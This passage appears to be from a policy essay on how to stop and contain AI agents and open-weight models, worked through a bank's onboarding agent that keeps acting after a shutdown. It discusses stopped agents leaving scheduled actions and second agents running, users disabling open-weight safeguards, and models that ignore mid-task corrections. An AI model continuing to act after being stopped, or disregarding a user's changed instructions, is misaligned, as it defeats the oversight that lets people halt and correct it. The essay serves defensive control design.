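Perez tried to measure how often anyone stops harmful AI, using 1,213 incidents from a public database. In about 80% of them, nobody stopped the system. For agents and physical systems, people mostly lacked the technical means to stop them, whereas for harms such as fraud and deepfakes they mostly lacked the legal authority. These results are rough, because two language models classified the incidents and the database contains only those that somebody reported.

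Control is easier to keep in some settings than in others. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems*, a report for the Australian government (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), distinguishes three settings: one organisation governs all the agents, several organisations share a set of rules, or the agents meet on the open internet with no central authority. A bank can keep its most important agents in the first setting, but a developer that sells agents to the public cannot keep all of its agents there.

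### Models that nobody can recall

Some developers publish a model's weights, the numerical settings that make it work, so that anyone can download and run it. If a closed model turns out to be dangerous, the developer can repair or withdraw it. With an open-weight model, the developer can stop offering the download, but existing copies remain. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026) gives the example of OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b, which had over 3 million downloads a month. Users can also disable the model's safeguards, and according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), developers cannot guarantee that users will install a corrected version.

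An open-weight model can be easier for a single bank to control. The bank runs it on its own servers, no supplier can replace or retire it, and the head of model risk can have it switched off at any time. The difficulty is for the public, because bank supervision assumes that an authority can always order some firm to stop a system. Thousands of firms and individuals, most of them unknown, may be running a downloaded model.

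For open-weight models, substitutes for the power to stop a system mostly have to come before release. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) describes opening access in stages, perhaps to selected researchers first, and watching what happens at each stage. Developers can also mark the weights so that investigators can recognise modified copies later. This may help trace a harmful system's origin, but it would not switch it off. The decision to publish therefore matters more than any later power to intervene.

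### A stop that leaves things safe

A kill switch can leave a trading firm with unwanted shares, but the firm can usually see how many it has and sell them on a market. Stopping an agent may leave a half-finished job that other people depend on.

Suppose a bank expects 40 new employees and asks an agent to prepare for their arrival. The agent can send email, buy goods and change code. It starts at 9 a.m. At 10 a.m. the head of IT notices that the agent is using an outdated plan, with the wrong start date and equipment, and stops the agent. By then it has ordered 40 laptops at $1,200 each and given the supplier the employees' home addresses. It has also switched off the bank's old program for creating user accounts but not yet switched on the new one.

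| | Email | Purchases | Code |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the stop ends | New messages | New orders by this agent | Further changes |
| What it leaves running | A reminder with the wrong start date, scheduled for 5 p.m. | A reservation for phones that becomes an order at noon; a second agent, with its own key, that is looking for desks | The change to the account program, which leaves the whole bank unable to create accounts |
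| What cannot be undone | 40 people have read the wrong start date, and the supplier knows their addresses | The supplier's 15% fee for taking back the laptops, or $7,200 | The loss of 12 pending account requests that the agent deleted without a copy |

A notice to the head of IT that the bank has cancelled a task does not prove that everything has stopped, as Zhu and Wang (2026) explain in *Authorization Revocation for Long-Running AI Agents*. Another company's system may already have accepted a message or a reservation and can act on it without checking with the agent again. In their software tests, an action that the agent had scheduled before the stop still went ahead when they only cancelled the task, but failed when they also blocked it at the service that would carry it out. They recommend reporting the result as "indeterminate" if any part of the evidence is missing, so that nobody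 assumes the stop succeeded.

The head of IT has two hours to cancel the phones and seven to cancel the reminder, but the account program is more urgent because other departments need it. She could restore the old version from a backup, but that could erase the work of any colleague who has edited the file since 9 a.m. Waghmare and Sufi found this problem in experiments with files. Merging the two versions worked when the edits were in separate paragraphs, but a person had to resolve overlapping edits.

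She could also return the agent to a saved point and let it try again. *AgentRewind* (2026) describes a tool that restores the agent and whatever surroundings the tool controls, which would not include the supplier. Wang and colleagues warn that a restored agent can repeat payments it has already made, so the bank might end up with 80 laptops. They also judged that restoring the agent's own state would have been enough in only 35 of their 95 failed runs. In most of the others, the fault was in a plan or policy that the agent would have followed again.

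Correcting the agent while it works would avoid some of this, if the agent reliably adjusted to the correction. *When Users Change Their Mind* (2026) tested six strong models on web tasks in which the user added, revised or withdrew a request midway. The models often kept working from outdated assumptions.

Perez compares stopping an agent to shutting down a chemical plant, where cutting the power at the wrong moment can cause the accident it was meant to prevent. Qualified operators therefore shut the plant down in a planned sequence. Perez reviewed 40 AI laws, policies and company frameworks and found binding requirements on stopping in seven. None fully explained how to coordinate a stop, what to preserve or when the system may resume. A bank could write its own shutdown sequence for each agent, but only for tasks it can foresee.

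### What limits on the agent can restore

Much of the trouble in the example comes from what the bank allowed the agent to do. Few banks would let a new employee spend $48,000, write to outsiders and change live software in the first hour. If the bank limited the agent as it would a new employee, it would have much less to deal with after the stop at 10 a.m.

| Limit | What the head of IT finds after the stop |
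|---|---|
| The agent drafts messages to outsiders, and a person sends them | 40 unsent drafts |
| Orders go through the bank's purchasing system, with a cap of $2,000 a day before approval | One laptop on order and a request for 39 more |
| The agent changes a copy of the code, and a person decides whether to use it | An unfinished copy that nobody depends on |
| Every key expires after 15 minutes unless the bank renews it | A second agent that loses its access by 10:15 |

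These limits restore a good deal of what bank controls rely on. The purchasing system is a gateway, the cap expresses part of the risk in money, and the expiring keys deal with copies that nobody counted. The bank could also use an agent with a narrower job. Staufer and colleagues note that HubSpot's agents work mainly with a company's internal databases and tools, which limits the harm they can do outside it. The OCC's risk tiers can similarly take an agent's permissions into account. *Before giving AI agents power, bankers should ask questions* (Cao, 2026), an American Banker article, advises banks to settle the limits of delegation, the consequences of errors and who can intervene.

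This reply is largely convincing for a bank that uses agents in its own business. The bank can choose the tools, the caps and the gateway, and it can refuse to use an agent that does not work within them. Its validators would still struggle to test open-ended work, and a person could still approve a draft with the wrong date in it, but banks already have these problems with their human staff.

The limits also make the agent less useful, so people will want to loosen them. An employee who has to read and send 40 drafts may wonder why the agent can't do it. Staufer and colleagues found that four of the five browser agents asked for approval only at high-risk steps such as logging in and paying. Asking only at those steps is convenient, but it would let an email with 40 home addresses go out unchecked.

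The reply is weakest for developers. They can build spending caps and approval steps into their products, but they cannot make every customer use them or control how people use downloaded weights. They do control the agents they run themselves, but limits on those agents can still fail, as they did in OpenAI's July incident, so a developer has to test the limits as well as the switch. The timed drills in the draft requirement for developers could test both. Before the drill, an engineer would have an agent schedule a harmless message and start a second agent. An hour after the stop, she would check whether the message had gone out and whether the second agent was still running.
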